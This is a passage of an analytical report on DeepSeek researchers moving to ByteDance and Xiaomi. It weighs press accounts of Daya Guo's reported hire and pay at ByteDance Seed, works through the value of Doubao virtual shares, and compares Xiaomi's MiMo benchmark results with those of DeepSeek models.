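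Both reports can be true. V3.2 improved DeepSeek's agent abilities, but adding such abilities to a general model takes far fewer people and chips than a research programme devoted to agents. "Low priority" would then mean that DeepSeek gave agents less priority than Guo wanted, not that it was ignoring them.

ByteDance was hardly more committed in 2025, when its own managers kept telling the coding teams that each model would be the last. Its priorities changed at the start of 2026, when, according to 超聚焦, it reorganised its agent and coding work. Caixin Global (2026) described Doubao 2.0, released that February, as a model for complex tasks and agent workflows, and LatePost reported that ByteDance's next generation of models would concentrate on agents. This change could explain why Guo chose ByteDance in the spring, but not why he was already thinking of leaving DeepSeek the previous autumn,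 when ByteDance had little more to offer him in this area.

DeepSeek changed course soon afterwards. Around the time he left, it had begun to advertise for people who knew agent products such as Claude Code and Manus, and in October it put its Harness team into a new product department. Guo probably would not be running that department if he had stayed, a question 超聚焦 raises. The job covers product, design and engineering, while his record is in training models, and DeepSeek gave it to Cui Tianyi, who had spent nearly nine years in quantitative trading.

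Other motives may have mattered as much, most obviously pay, but also rank. DeepSeek's research team had only two levels, Liang and everybody else, so a researcher who wanted to lead a group had no position to move up to. Working hours, however, were a reason to stay. According to LabIndex, most people at DeepSeek went home between six and seven in the evening, while engineers at ByteDance worked 70 to 80 hours a week.

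No available statement from Guo himself settles why he moved. The only remark of his that 字母榜精选 repeats is from an interview about his student days, in which he said he met his university's hardest publication requirement on the third day of his doctorate. The account of his motive comes from other people, speaking anonymously, and is flattering to both Guo and ByteDance, the two parties most likely to know. It therefore deserves less confidence than the fact of the move.

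### The evidence that he joined Seed

LatePost has a good record on personnel news, and a hire is much easier to verify than a salary. The Paper, a separate newsroom, also confirmed the hire. Its sources may have been the same people, so its confirmation isn't fully independent, but it makes a simple mistake about identity or timing less likely.

Li's denial is also some evidence that Guo joined ByteDance, because Li disputed only the pay. Hua goes a little too far in reading this as indirect confirmation, since companies often avoid discussing named employees. Still, it would be strange to dispute only the pay if the report was wrong about the hire itself.

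On 29 April, KrASIA's *DeepSeek V4 report lists ten departures* named four companies that had hired DeepSeek researchers since mid-2025: ByteDance, Tencent, Xiaomi and DeepRoute.ai, which develops self-driving systems. KrASIA did not say who had joined which company, but other reports place Wang at Tencent, Luo Fuli at Xiaomi and Ruan Chong, who worked on models for text and images, at DeepRoute.ai. Guo is the most likely ByteDance hire, but Wei Haoran is another possibility. Wei, who led work on reading text from images, had left around Chinese New Year, and LabIndex had no information on his new employer.

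Published research has not yet clarified Guo's move. *Seed2.0 Model Card* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) does not list the name Daya Guo among its contributors. This is expected, because the card appeared in mid-2026 but describes a model that ByteDance released in February, before he joined. His absence would prove little in any case, because the card for an earlier model, *Seed1.8 Model Card* (Gao, Dai and colleagues, 2026), lists some contributors under aliases used inside the company.

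In June, Guo's own page, *Daya Guo*, on Hugging Face, a site where researchers share models and papers, listed no organisation. It showed seven papers, the latest from January 2026. The page did not mention DeepSeek either, so the missing organisation is not evidence against a move to ByteDance.

All this makes the hire very likely. The job title and grade are less certain, because both come from press reports that neither 超聚焦 nor Tech Buzz China identifies, and someone repeating a colleague's account can easily turn "one of the leads" into "the lead".

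### How the story changed abroad

Bloomberg published Wang's item at 8:12 p.m. Beijing time on 16 April. It did not include Li's denial, which came that same evening. Wang wrote only that Guo would help develop large models and did not mention agents, so English-speaking readers would not have learned from the item what ByteDance wanted him for.

The South China Morning Post's article of the same day did mention agents, judging by its headline as listed in LabIndex's directory entry for Seed. But that headline calls Guo the lead author of R1, presumably because of the R1 paper's alphabetical author list. LatePost had accurately called him a core researcher.

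Three days later, Воробьева reported the story for the Russian technology site Ferra.ru, citing the South China Morning Post. She described Guo as a leading researcher on R1 and gave the figure of 100 million yuan a year without Bloomberg's warning that it depended on the value of his options. Her article was otherwise the more careful of the two. It included Li's denial, his explanation of how Seed staff could earn large sums, and a statement that nobody had confirmed the move. Yicai Global, much closer to the events, had described LatePost's report only as "online rumors".

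Most later accounts presented the move as fact, though in June Tech Buzz China still wrote that Guo had "reportedly" joined Seed. LabIndex's directory lists him without qualification, giving a start date of April 2026 and the role of large-model research lead, a title that matches neither of the earlier descriptions. It also credits him with proposing GRPO. On 1 December, VietTimes' *Doanh nghiệp Trung Quốc tung đãi ngộ gì để nhân tài AI* reported that he led a team developing agents and qualified only the pay, which it said ByteDance had not confirmed.

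None of these later accounts cites a new source for the hire. The growing certainty comes from repetition, so the number of articles that mention Guo's job at ByteDance is a poor measure of how well established the hire is.

### Seed's work on agents since April 2026

ByteDance had a clear reason to want someone with Guo's background. Seed2.0, its main model series when he joined, was strong in mathematics and in understanding images but, by ByteDance's own account, behind Anthropic's Claude in writing code. The Decoder's *Bytedance's Seed2.0 adds even more price pressure on Western AI models* reproduced the scores from February 2026, in per cent:

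| Test | Type of task | Seed2.0 Pro | Claude Opus 4.5 | GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench 2.0 | Jobs done through a computer's command line | 55.8 | 60.2 | 62.4 |
| SWE-bench Verified | Repairing real faults in open-source software | 76.5 | 80.9 | 80.0 |
| SWE-Bench Pro | Longer and harder repairs | 46.9 | 55.4 | 55.6 |
| Multi-SWE-Bench | Repairs in several programming languages | 45.2 | 52.8 | 47.7 |
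| SWE-Lancer | Freelance programming jobs | 49.4 | 56.1 | 48.9 |

Claude Opus 4.5 beat Seed2.0 Pro on all five, by 4.4 points on the first two tests and by 8.5 on the harder repairs. Seed2.0 Pro was far cheaper, at about $0.47 per million input tokens compared with $5 for Claude. A low price matters less for an agent than for a chatbot, because a mistake early in a long task can waste every later step.

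ByteDance released Seed 2.1 in June, about two months after Guo reportedly arrived. A team has to settle a base model's size and most of its training data long before release, so he could have influenced at most the last rounds of post-training, and nobody has reported that he did.

In July, Seed published *EdgeBench* (2026), which studies how much agents improve after training when they work on one task for a very long time, trying things and seeing the results. Seed's researchers gave agents 134 tasks, from software engineering and formal mathematics to games, and recorded about 38,000 hours of work. Averaged over all the tasks, performance followed an S-shaped curve when plotted against the logarithm of time, with an almost perfect fit (R² = 0.998, where 1 is exact). In the middle of the curve, each further gain requires multiplying the time spent, and progress eventually levels off.

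The curve fits well partly because averaging over 134 tasks smooths out most of the irregularities in any one task. A company planning how long to run an agent on a particular job would need to know how well the curve holds for that job. Agents' learning speed also roughly doubled every three months across successive generations of models, which is the more striking result.

*EdgeBench* is close to the work that Guo reportedly joined Seed to do, but that is not enough to credit him with it. The study lists ByteDance Seed as its author and Shu Zhong as the contact. The project, with its 38,000 hours of recorded work, may also have begun before Guo arrived. Seed's other listed releases for July and early August were models for audio, video and live conversation.

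In August, Seed reorganised its foundation-model research into four new departments, all reporting to Wu Yonghui. Webull carried the most detailed account:

- Pretrain Data brings together the teams that had been preparing training data separately for text, code, images and speech.
- Horizon RL combines reinforcement learning staff from several groups and is meant to raise the models' basic intelligence.
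- Product Posttrain-Work, under Qin Yujia, turns models into agents for business use and tunes them for office tasks.
- Product Posttrain-Chat, under Zhu Wenjia, handles conversation for consumers.

Guo is not among the four heads. (Webull's text is a machine translation that garbles some names, but none of the four resembles his.) This is consistent with the April reports, which described him as one of several leads, not a department head. His experience would suit either Horizon RL, which works on reinforcement learning, or the Work department, which works on agents, but no source places him in either.

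The new structure also separates making models better at long tasks from fitting them into products, two jobs that the phrase "agent lead" had covered. The April description of his role may therefore be out of date, though VietTimes still used a version of it in December.

ByteDance's main agent product is Doubao Work, an assistant for office tasks. According to TechNode, it connects to Feishu, ByteDance's workplace software, so that it can use a company's own information when producing documents, spreadsheets and presentations. TechNode reported earlier that the reorganisation made the Work department responsible for agent abilities in Doubao and Dola, another ByteDance assistant. Neither report mentions Guo.

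On 5 December, Zhu said that ByteDance was still fairly far behind the leading laboratories in the current wave of AI because they had started earlier and built up more research knowledge and engineering experience, according to UDN's *字節跳動：陸本土AI晶片將為大規模訓練提供支撐*. His remark means that nobody can yet cite a lead in agents as proof that hiring Guo paid off. But Zhu was not judging Guo, and eight months is a short time to judge one researcher in a division of nearly 2,000 people.

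A model card with Guo's name on it would be the first direct evidence of what he has worked on at ByteDance. Seed published the Seed2.0 model card more than four months after releasing the model. If the delay is similar, the cards for models released in late 2026 will appear in the spring of 2027, and they may list him under an alias.

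## The reported pay of 100 million yuan a year

LatePost estimated what Guo might gain over four years, and the figure depended on a share price that ByteDance sets. Headlines called this estimate a salary, and Li Liang then denied that anyone had such a salary. That change of wording explains most of the apparent contradiction between LatePost's report and Li's denial.

### LatePost's claim and Li's denial

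According to etnet's account of the article, Guo's package consisted of cash, ByteDance options and Doubao shares. The valuation of several hundred million yuan was based on the Doubao share price continuing to rise until the shares fully vested after four years. An average of nearly 100 million yuan a year, which Wang converted to $14.7 million, would total close to 400 million yuan over that period.

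None of the accounts gives Guo's cash pay, the number of options or Doubao shares, or the future price behind the estimate. Guo might therefore have a large award that needs only a small rise in price to be worth 100 million yuan a year, or a much smaller one that reaches that value only if the price multiplies.

Li replied on social media the same day. His points compare with LatePost's as follows:

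| Subject | LatePost, as relayed by etnet | Li | Conflict? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parts of the package | Cash, ByteDance options, Doubao shares | The same three for all Seed technical staff | No |
| Vesting | Doubao shares vest over four years | All options vest over four years | No |
| Conditions | The total depends on the Doubao share price | Staff need not meet special conditions to get the full award, but its value moves with the price | No |
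| Yearly pay | Gains could average nearly 100 million yuan | No recent hire has a salary of nearly 100 million yuan | Only if "salary" includes future gains |
| Possible total | Several hundred million yuan for Guo | Hundreds of millions for some staff, if the business does very well | No, but Li did not say that Guo was one of them |

The word Li used, 年薪, normally means annual salary, though people in the industry also use it for a whole yearly package. Even if he meant the whole package, his statement and LatePost's could both be true, because ByteDance would naturally value a share award at the price on the day of the grant, while LatePost's sources assumed a higher price in 2030.

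Li's remark about special conditions is a little odd, because the only one mentioned in etnet's summary of LatePost is the rising price. He may have been responding to a detail that etnet left out, or to another version of the story.

The uniform pay structure is weaker evidence than it sounds, because it determines what kinds of pay people get and when the awards vest, but not how much each person gets. Two researchers could have the same structure while one received 50 times as many shares as the other.

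Li allowed that some of Guo's colleagues might earn several hundred million yuan, and he did not contradict LatePost by ruling out such a package for Guo. This makes LatePost's figure believable as a best case, although Li also had a reason to mention such sums, since they make Seed attractive to recruits.

In July, 新浪网's *32岁字节跳动Seed研究员郭达雅* (2026) went further and said cross-checking had shown that the 100 million yuan was an optimistic estimate of gains over four years. This reading is sensible, but the article names no new source and ends with a notice that AI wrote it.

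### What a Doubao share is

Doubao shares are virtual stock, which normally entitles an employee to a payment from the employer based on an internal price, but not to votes or ownership in the company. According to 凤凰网's *消息称字节Seed豆包股价格升至14.85美元* (2026), the scheme is formally called the Doubao Long-Term Incentive Plan and covers the large-model business connected with Doubao.

ByteDance sets the price of its shares, decides when to buy them back and writes the rules. In *豆包，字节的新赔率*, the columnist 氪研社 (2026) compared the company to a casino owner who sets up the table and runs the bank.

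Seed's staff were the first to get the shares, and 凤凰网 expected ByteDance to extend them to other teams that work closely on Doubao's models. *字节Seed启动大模型校招,全球招募100位2027届AI人才* (心月, 2026) reports that on 1 April 2026, two weeks before LatePost's article, Seed began recruiting about 100 people worldwide from the graduating class of 2027. Seed offered Doubao shares to those who qualified and to outstanding interns, so the shares aren't only for star researchers. The article called ByteDance's grant price at the time very good value, in language close to an advertisement.

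氪研社 argued that granting more options under ByteDance's established scheme would have been a poor way to reward AI researchers, because the company is so large. Suppose a better model adds $10 billion to ByteDance's value. Its ordinary options would rise by 2.5% if the whole company were worth $400 billion, while Doubao shares would rise by 20% if the AI business were worth $50 billion (an invented figure). Start-ups can offer researchers that kind of leverage, and ByteDance wanted to match it without splitting off the business.

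The same leverage also magnifies losses. If Doubao lost its users to a rival while TikTok and Douyin prospered, Doubao shares would lose value even though ordinary options might not. Someone with all three kinds of pay has some protection against this, but LatePost's estimate depended on the Doubao shares, the riskiest of the three.

The Financial Times warned that the scheme could divide the workforce and leave other departments less willing to help the AI team, according to vc.ru's *ByteDance из-за борьбы за кадры начала предлагать сотрудникам ИИ-подразделения «льготные» опционы*. The concern is reasonable because Doubao depends on other parts of ByteDance for users and computing power, and staff there would not share in the gains.

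### Why the shares seemed to appear twice

LatePost mentioned Doubao shares in April. According to etnet, the Financial Times reported in late May that ByteDance had offered Seed staff the right to buy the shares at $13 each that month, and that it had never before issued shares tied to a single business unit. At first glance, this suggests that the shares did not exist when Guo supposedly received them.

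The shares existed before LatePost's article. ByteDance began the plan in October 2025, according to 凤凰网, and first bought shares back from staff on 15 April 2026, the day before the article. The Financial Times gave a price of about $10 for the end of 2025, as Οικονομικός Ταχυδρόμος's *ByteDance* (2026) noted, so it also knew that the shares were not new. The word "first" referred to the type of share.

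In May, Seed told eligible staff that they could take their year-end bonus in Doubao shares instead of cash. A person familiar with the matter told National Business Daily that staff were only being given this choice and that there was no formal subscription, according to Jiemian's *ByteDance AI staff can opt to receive bonuses in "Doubao shares"*. The Financial Times cited four sources for its version, and ByteDance declined to comment.

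The two accounts differ less than they seem to, because an employee who gives up $13,000 of bonus for 1,000 shares has in effect bought them at $13 each. Under the Financial Times' version, though, staff could presumably have invested their savings as well, rather than being limited to their bonuses.

### The price since October 2025

ByteDance has raised the price each time it has reported a new one to staff. Ordinary ByteDance options have risen much more slowly:

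| Date | Doubao share | Ordinary ByteDance option | Event |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fourth quarter of 2025 | $10.00 | – | ByteDance makes the first grants |
| April 2026 | $13.08 | $229.50 | First buyback of Doubao shares |
| June 2026 | $14.85 | $235.50 | Internal notice to Seed staff on the 16th |
| 31 August 2026 | $17.02 | – | ByteDance also enlarges the grants |
| October 2026 | – | $241.35 | Buyback of ordinary options |

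氪研社 reported the $10 starting price, and 凤凰网 reported the April and June prices. The Chinese business outlet 第一财经 reported the August increase in a short article, which 东方财富网 reproduced in *字节跳动上调豆包股价近15%* (2026). By these figures, Doubao shares gained 70% in less than a year and 30% between April and August. Ordinary options gained 5% between April and October.

These increases are weaker evidence of success than a rise on a stock exchange, because nobody outside ByteDance trades in the shares. A company that wants its staff to see early gains can start with a low price and raise it. But the Financial Times found the valuation low compared with those of rival Chinese AI laboratories, which would leave room for real gains. It also attributed the rise since the end of 2025 to better models and faster sales of ByteDance's models through its cloud business.

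A price per share also does not show what the whole business is worth unless the number of shares is known. Deep News' *ByteDance's Seed Division Issues Million-Level Stock Options* (2025) mentioned earlier reports of a separate option scheme for Seed's core staff that used a valuation of $5 billion. At $10 each, that would mean 500 million shares. But ByteDance has since told investors that it plans to offer staff in its AI division 300 million shares tracking the AI business, according to one person cited in The Business Times' *TikTok owner ByteDance plans US$6 billion buyback at US$400 billion valuation*. That would be 60% of the 500 million, and ByteDance is unlikely to promise its staff so much of the AI business's value, so the $5 billion valuation probably came from an earlier scheme or was based on a different number of shares.

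When the share price rose in August, ByteDance also gave Seed staff more ways to get the shares. The Standard reported that the shares would make up about 5% of total pay for certain employees, who could also swap part of their cash salary for more. The limit on this swap was 20% for some staff at levels L2 and L3, and 25 to 30% for some at L3 and L4. The reported limits don't cover L8, Guo's reported grade.

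At 5%, an engineer with total pay of 2 million yuan would receive 100,000 yuan of it in Doubao shares. If the share price tripled, the engineer would gain 200,000 yuan, or 10% of a year's pay. LatePost's estimate for Guo depended on the Doubao share price, so the shares would have to make up much more than 5% of his package. Li's uniform structure allows for that because it leaves the amounts open.

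### How far the price would have to rise

A hypothetical example shows how far the price would have to rise to match LatePost's estimate. Suppose that a researcher receives one million Doubao options at $13, and that a dollar is worth 6.8 yuan, the rate behind Wang's conversion. Each $1 rise in the price then adds $1 million, or 6.8 million yuan, to the researcher's gain. A gain of 300 million yuan, or about $44 million, requires a price of about $57. A gain of 400 million yuan, enough for an average of 100 million a year, requires a price of about $72.

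This treats the award as a true option, whose holder profits only from the rise above $13. Accounts of the scheme are not clear on that point. Li called the awards Doubao options, while most reports call them shares with a grant price. If the grant price only serves to work out how many shares an employee gets for a given amount of pay, then the holder keeps the full value of each share:

| Price after four years | Gain on one million options at $13 | Value of one million full shares |
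|---|---|---|
| $13 | nothing | 88 million yuan |
| $14 | 7 million yuan | 95 million yuan |
| $17.02 | 27 million yuan | 116 million yuan |
| $57 | 299 million yuan | 388 million yuan |
| $72 | 401 million yuan | 490 million yuan |

ByteDance staff take shares in place of bonuses and salary, which suggests that these are full shares rather than options. Few people would exchange $13,000 in cash for 1,000 options that were worthless unless the price rose. But the shares that ByteDance grants on hiring may have different terms.

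The price would have to grow about 45% a year to go from $13 to $57 in four years, and about 53% a year to reach $72. Both rates are plausible, since the price grew faster than that in its first year. Keeping up such growth for four years is much harder, though, because the early rises started from a low base that ByteDance chose.

The size of the award can be roughly checked against the plan for 300 million shares. If all of Guo's 400 million yuan (about $59 million) came from full Doubao shares at the August price of $17.02, he would need about 3.5 million of them, or 1.2% of the 300 million. That is a lot for one person in a division of nearly 2,000, but possible for a researcher whom three companies wanted. If he instead held options granted at $13.08, he would need about 15 million to gain the same amount at the August price. That is 5% of the total, which is hard to believe, so he would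 need either full shares or a much higher share price to reach 400 million yuan. His cash and ordinary options would reduce the number of Doubao shares or options needed by an unknown amount.

An equal split of the 300 million shares among Seed's staff would give each person about 150,000, worth about 17 million yuan if counted as full shares at the August price. That does not fit with shares making up 5% of some people's pay. ByteDance probably plans to spread the shares over several years or a larger group, or to give holders only the rise in price.

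### Turning the shares into money

Holders of Doubao shares can sell some of them to ByteDance, as the April buyback showed, and 凤凰网 described the arrangement as similar to the one for ordinary options. The detailed limits for Doubao shares are not public, but a leaked letter to staff about the October buyback revealed those for ordinary options, which are stricter than Li's "four years" suggests.

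According to 凤凰网's *字节跳动开启新一轮期权回购* (2026), staff could sell back these shares of each batch of options:

- For options that form part of the regular pay package, half the batch as soon as it vests, and another 10% of it after each full year.
- For options awarded for good performance since the start of 2026, 55% on vesting and another 15% a year. Staff could sell all of their older performance options on vesting.
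- For options paid as a bonus, half one year after the first vesting date and the rest a year later.

According to the letter, options granted on joining also take about five years to vest in full, whereas Li had said four. The five-year figure most likely refers to the selling limit, because half a batch plus 10% a year comes to 100% after five years. For recent performance options, the same calculation gives three years, close to the three to four years stated in the letter.

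Guo could have to wait years to sell options that have already vested. Suppose his ordinary options vest in four equal yearly batches. When the last batch vests, in 2030, he could have sold 80% of the first, 70% of the second, 60% of the third and half of the fourth, or 65% in all. He could not sell the last of them until 2035. If Doubao shares have similar limits, then even in LatePost's best case, after four years much of the money would still be in shares he could not yet sell.

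Leaving early can also be expensive. Former employees lose their unvested options, and in April 2026 they received $201.96 for each vested one, 12% less than current staff, according to 聯合新聞網's *字節啟動新一輪回購 最新估值破6000億美元*. In October, ByteDance paid the full price to people who had recently left because of changes in its business, though not necessarily to those who had resigned to join a rival.

A stock market listing would give holders of ordinary options another way to sell, but it may not happen within Guo's first four years at ByteDance. The company has asked its investors for more time, until December 2030, to go public or let outside shareholders sell their entire stakes, according to The Business Times. Options granted when Guo joined should vest about eight months before that date. A ByteDance listing would not by itself create a market for Doubao shares.

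Until then, he would also have to accept ByteDance's own valuation. The October buyback price of $241.35 values the company at about $400 billion, while some private sales of its stock have valued it at close to $500 billion. His ordinary options might therefore be worth more than the buyback price implies. Doubao shares have no outside buyers whose prices could be compared with ByteDance's valuation.

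### Comparisons with other offers

The closest parallel is Yao Shunyu, whom Tencent hired from OpenAI. In September 2025, a person familiar with the matter told Bloomberg that Tencent had offered Yao up to 100 million yuan, according to Mint (2025). The source did not explain what Yao would have to do to get the full amount. Chinese media had already reported a figure above 100 million. Tencent responded with a screenshot of one such headline stamped "rumor", but did not say which part was wrong.

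Yao did join Tencent, so the stamp did not indicate whether the hire was real. This supports reading Li's denial narrowly as well, but it does not confirm the pay in either case. The two figures may also measure different things, because Bloomberg did not say that Yao's 100 million was a yearly sum. If it covered four years, Guo's reported package would be nearly four times as large.

UBTech, a Chinese robot maker, offered $18 million for an AI scientist, according to a headline that Wang added to the item on Guo. That is about 122 million yuan, more than Guo's reported yearly average. But an advertised sum also serves as publicity, and the company may never pay it.

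Mint mentioned reports that the American company Meta had offered signing bonuses of $100 million, or 680 million yuan. One such bonus would be more than LatePost's sources thought Guo could gain in total over four years.

ByteDance's awards to the rest of Seed were far smaller. Deep News reported in September 2025 that Seed's technical staff would get 90,000, 110,000 or 130,000 ByteDance options a month for 18 months, depending on level and performance. These figures are almost certainly the value of the options in yuan, not the number of options. The April 2026 buyback price was 14.5% above the previous one, which puts the previous price at about $200, so 90,000 options would have been worth some $18 million a month to each employee. If the figures are in yuan, the awards total 1.6 to 2.3 million yuan over 18 months, which fits the "million-level" in the headline.

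Even so, colleagues elsewhere in ByteDance envied what they called the "golden department", and one person in the industry joked that rivals would no longer be able to poach from Seed, though Tencent did so within months. ByteDance also enlarged its general budgets for bonuses and pay rises in December 2025, but its 2026 budget for recruiting specialists and funding research, which Caixin Global put at 5 billion yuan, is a better comparison for a single contract. Guo's reported 100 million yuan a year would be 2% of that budget if ByteDance paid him in cash, which it evidently does not.

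| Person or group | Reported amount | What the amount measures |
|---|---|---|
| Guo at ByteDance | Nearly 100 million yuan a year | Average gain over four years if the Doubao share price keeps rising |
| Yao at Tencent | Up to 100 million yuan | Top of an offer, over an unstated period |
| UBTech's AI scientist | About 122 million yuan | Amount offered to candidates |
| Seed technical staff, from September 2025 | Probably 1.1 to 1.6 million yuan a year | Extra options on top of normal pay |
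| AI algorithm engineers in China | 400,000 to 900,000 yuan a year | Range in a recruiter's survey |

The last row comes from a second-quarter 2026 survey by the recruitment firm 尚贤达, as reported by 新浪网. The best-paid engineers in the survey earned more than 1.2 million yuan, while the average wage at urban employers outside the private sector was about 122,000. The figures are about the size expected, but an AI system wrote the 新浪网 article, so they need checking against the survey itself.

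On these numbers, Guo would at best earn more than 100 times as much as an AI engineer at the top of the ordinary range, and about 800 times the average wage. But the survey covers current pay, while LatePost's estimate assumes that share prices will rise for four years. A fair comparison would use Guo's annual cash pay from ByteDance, which nobody has reported.

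## Luo Fuli's move from DeepSeek to Xiaomi

Luo Fuli's work at Xiaomi is easier to assess than Guo's at ByteDance, which nobody outside the company can yet examine. Xiaomi has published detailed technical reports on its MiMo models from before and after she began leading the team. The models have improved greatly since she arrived. MiMo performed about as well as DeepSeek in the fullest comparison Xiaomi has published, and later claims that it is ahead rest on a few tests. Her share of the improvement is unknown because Xiaomi also enlarged the team and the budget.

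### Her work at DeepSeek and the offer from Xiaomi

Luo, born in 1995, studied computational linguistics at Peking University. She worked on multilingual models at Alibaba's DAMO Academy, then in 2022 joined DeepSeek's parent hedge fund, High-Flyer, according to Tech Buzz China's *LUO Fuli (罗福莉)* (2026).

Press accounts credit Luo with work on different DeepSeek models. 김 wrote in the Korean newspaper Dong-A Ilbo in February 2025 that she played a key role in R1, while Wallstreetcn's *Lei Jun's annual salary of tens of millions* (2024) called her a core researcher on V3. Tech Buzz China describes her as a core developer of V2, which DeepSeek released in May 2024, and most later accounts agree. She is also one of the R1 paper's nearly 200 authors.

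Wallstreetcn reported on 29 December 2024 that Xiaomi's founder, Lei Jun, had hired Luo for "tens of millions" of yuan a year. Most other accounts give 10 million. The difference probably comes from translation, because the Chinese word for ten million, 千万, is also used loosely for sums of that order. Tiền Phong's *Nữ chuyên gia AI hàng đầu thăng tiến thần tốc* relayed a version in which Lei himself announced that he wanted to recruit her for 10 million. The Standard's *AI prodigy Luo Fuli joins Xiaomis large model team* still treated the offer as a rumour in November 2025. If the 10 million figure is right, the offer was a tenth of the yearly average that LatePost's sources gave for Guo, but it came before R1 made DeepSeek's researchers famous. Luo's actual pay at Xiaomi is unknown.

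In February 2025 김 relayed a Chinese report that Luo had left DeepSeek for another job, though her new employer was unconfirmed. On February 18 Luo asked on social media for less attention. "I only want to work on difficult and right things in peace," she wrote, as translated in Peking University's *How Luo Fuli Keeps an Earthy Touch as she Soars* (2026).

Luo confirmed that she led the MiMo team in a post on X on 12 November 2025, according to Pandaily's *Ex-DeepSeek Core Developer Luo Fuli Joins Xiaomi to Lead MiMo Team*. She did not say when she had started. A Xiaomi paper that October had called her an "independent researcher", which many people took as a sign that a non-compete agreement still bound her. The paper was probably one on keeping mixture-of-experts models stable during reinforcement learning, which Xiaomi's later reports cite with an F. Luo as last author. She was therefore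 working with Xiaomi's researchers at least a month before the announcement, and perhaps for much longer.

### MiMo before she arrived

Xiaomi released its first MiMo model in April 2025, more than six months before Luo confirmed her job there. The technical report on the model, *MiMo* (2025), does not list her as an author. *Xiaomi MiMo*, a copy of a Wikipedia article, credits the model to a team under Luo but also states that she joined in late 2025.

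The table compares the main models with DeepSeek's from about the same time. Active parameters are those the model uses for each token.

| MiMo model | Release | Parameters (active) | Pre-training tokens | Result against DeepSeek |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MiMo-7B | April 2025 | 7 billion (all) | 25 trillion | Well below R1, but better than R1's 7-billion-parameter offshoot |
| V2-Flash | December 2025 | 309 billion (15 billion) | 27 trillion | Ahead of V3.2 on 7 of 17 scores, behind on 9 |
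| V2.5-Pro | April 2026 | 1.02 trillion (42 billion) | 27 trillion | Ahead of V4-Pro on several tests, according to Xiaomi |
| V2.6-Pro | Autumn 2026 | 1.02 trillion (42 billion) | 30 trillion | No DeepSeek model in Xiaomi's main table |

MiMo-7B was very good for its size, scoring 68.2% on AIME 2024 and 55.4% on AIME 2025. DeepSeek had made small models by training Alibaba's Qwen models on R1's answers, and the 7-billion-parameter one scored 55.5% and 38.8%. The full R1, nearly 100 times larger than MiMo-7B, scored much higher, at 79.8% and 75%.

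Xiaomi was already using DeepSeek's published methods. It trained MiMo-7B with a modified GRPO that included two of the changes from ByteDance's *DAPO*. It also followed DeepSeek-V3 by training the model to predict several tokens ahead. The main model can check these extra predictions in one pass, so it runs faster.

The team also had ideas of its own. R1's reward for programs was all-or-nothing, so a model could learn nothing from problems it never fully solved. Xiaomi's researchers sorted the tests by difficulty and gave partial credit for passing some of them. They also reorganised the training system so that chips spent less time waiting, which made reinforcement learning 2.29 times as fast. Luo thus took over a team that could already train a competitive small model from scratch.

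### MiMo-V2-Flash and DeepSeek-V3.2

Luo presented MiMo-V2-Flash on 17 December 2025, five weeks after confirming her job at Xiaomi. Five weeks is too short to design a model of this size, pre-train it and then train it on more than 100,000 programming tasks, so most of the work must have been done before she confirmed the job, whether or not she took part in it. Xiaomi's *MiMo-V2-Flash Technical Report* (2026) describes the pre-training recipe as largely that of MiMo-7B, and 16 of the earlier model's 21 core authors worked on the new one. Luo is the report's corresponding author.

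Xiaomi compared the model with V3.2, which DeepSeek released the same month. These are some of the scores, in per cent:

| Test | Type of task | MiMo-V2-Flash | DeepSeek-V3.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2025 | Competition mathematics | 94.1 | 93.1 |
| HMMT February 2025 | Harder competition mathematics | 84.4 | 92.5 |
| SWE-bench Verified | Repairing real software faults | 73.4 | 73.1 |
| Terminal-Bench 2.0 | Jobs done through a command line | 38.5 | 46.4 |
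| BrowseComp | Finding obscure facts online | 45.4 | 51.4 |
| MRCR | Finding details in very long texts | 45.7 | 55.5 |

In the full table, MiMo led by at most 2.2 points, while DeepSeek led by as much as 9.8. V2-Flash came close to V3.2 with less than half the parameters, but did not overtake it. At the launch, Luo said that V2-Flash ran three times as fast as V3.2 and cost less, according to TMTPost's *Luo Fuli Debuts Xiaomi MiMo-V2-Flash MoE Model at 2025 Ecosystem Partner Conference* (2025). Speed and cost may matter more than a few points on a test to Xiaomi, which wants to put AI into phones and cars.

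### The claim that Xiaomi overtook DeepSeek

GMT Eight's *China’s DeepSeek Imposes Anti-Poaching Condition in First External Fundraise* (2026) makes the usual press claim that Xiaomi's models have surpassed DeepSeek's on a number of benchmarks since Luo joined the company. This is literally true, even of V2-Flash, but a model can do that and still trail on most benchmarks.

The best evidence for an overall lead dates from spring 2026. In March, Xiaomi cited a ranking by the independent tester Artificial Analysis that put MiMo-V2-Pro eighth in the world and second in China. A month later, V2.5-Pro beat the new DeepSeek-V4-Pro on several tests and came first on two, GDPval-AA and Claw-Eval, according to Xiaomi's results in The Standard's *Xiaomi open-sources MiMo-V2.5 Pro model under MIT license, topping benchmarks*. Artificial Analysis runs GDPval-AA, which measures the quality of professional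 work, so Xiaomi did not design that test, but it did choose which results to publicise.

V2.5-Pro later did badly on harder tests of agents. Xiaomi published these scores in *MiMo-V2.6* (2026), in per cent:

| Test | V2.5-Pro | V2.6-Pro | Claude Opus 5 | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSWE (long software projects) | 19.0 | 71.9 | 74.0 | 73.0 |
| AutomationBench (office tasks across several applications) | 16.0 | 53.1 | 50.3 | 45.8 |
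| Terminal-Bench 4.0 | 1.5 | 34.9 | 49.0 | 39.9 |
| ExploitBench (attacking software flaws) | 16.6 | 47.9 | 70.0 | 78.5 |

V2.6-Pro is the most impressive result of Luo's time at Xiaomi, because its scores on several tests are close to those of leading American models. The comparison doesn't include DeepSeek, so we can't tell from these scores which Chinese company is ahead.

The V2.6 models have the same sizes as the V2.5 models and nearly the same amount of pre-training, so Xiaomi probably built them on the same base models and improved them mostly through later training. V2.6-Pro scored 58.4% on DeepSWE before its main round of reinforcement learning, which raised the score to 72.6%. About 39 of the roughly 53 points it gained over V2.5-Pro came before that round. Those points probably came from mid-training, a stage between pre-training and post-training in which the model learned from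 records of agents at work, and from a short round of fine-tuning.

The reinforcement learning alone cost $2.6 million, nearly nine times what DeepSeek reported for training R1-Zero and R1 together.

### Methods that passed between the companies

Xiaomi still based V2.6's reinforcement learning on GRPO. The model wrote 16 answers to each question, as R1-Zero had, but Xiaomi used 1,568 questions per step, compared with DeepSeek's 32.

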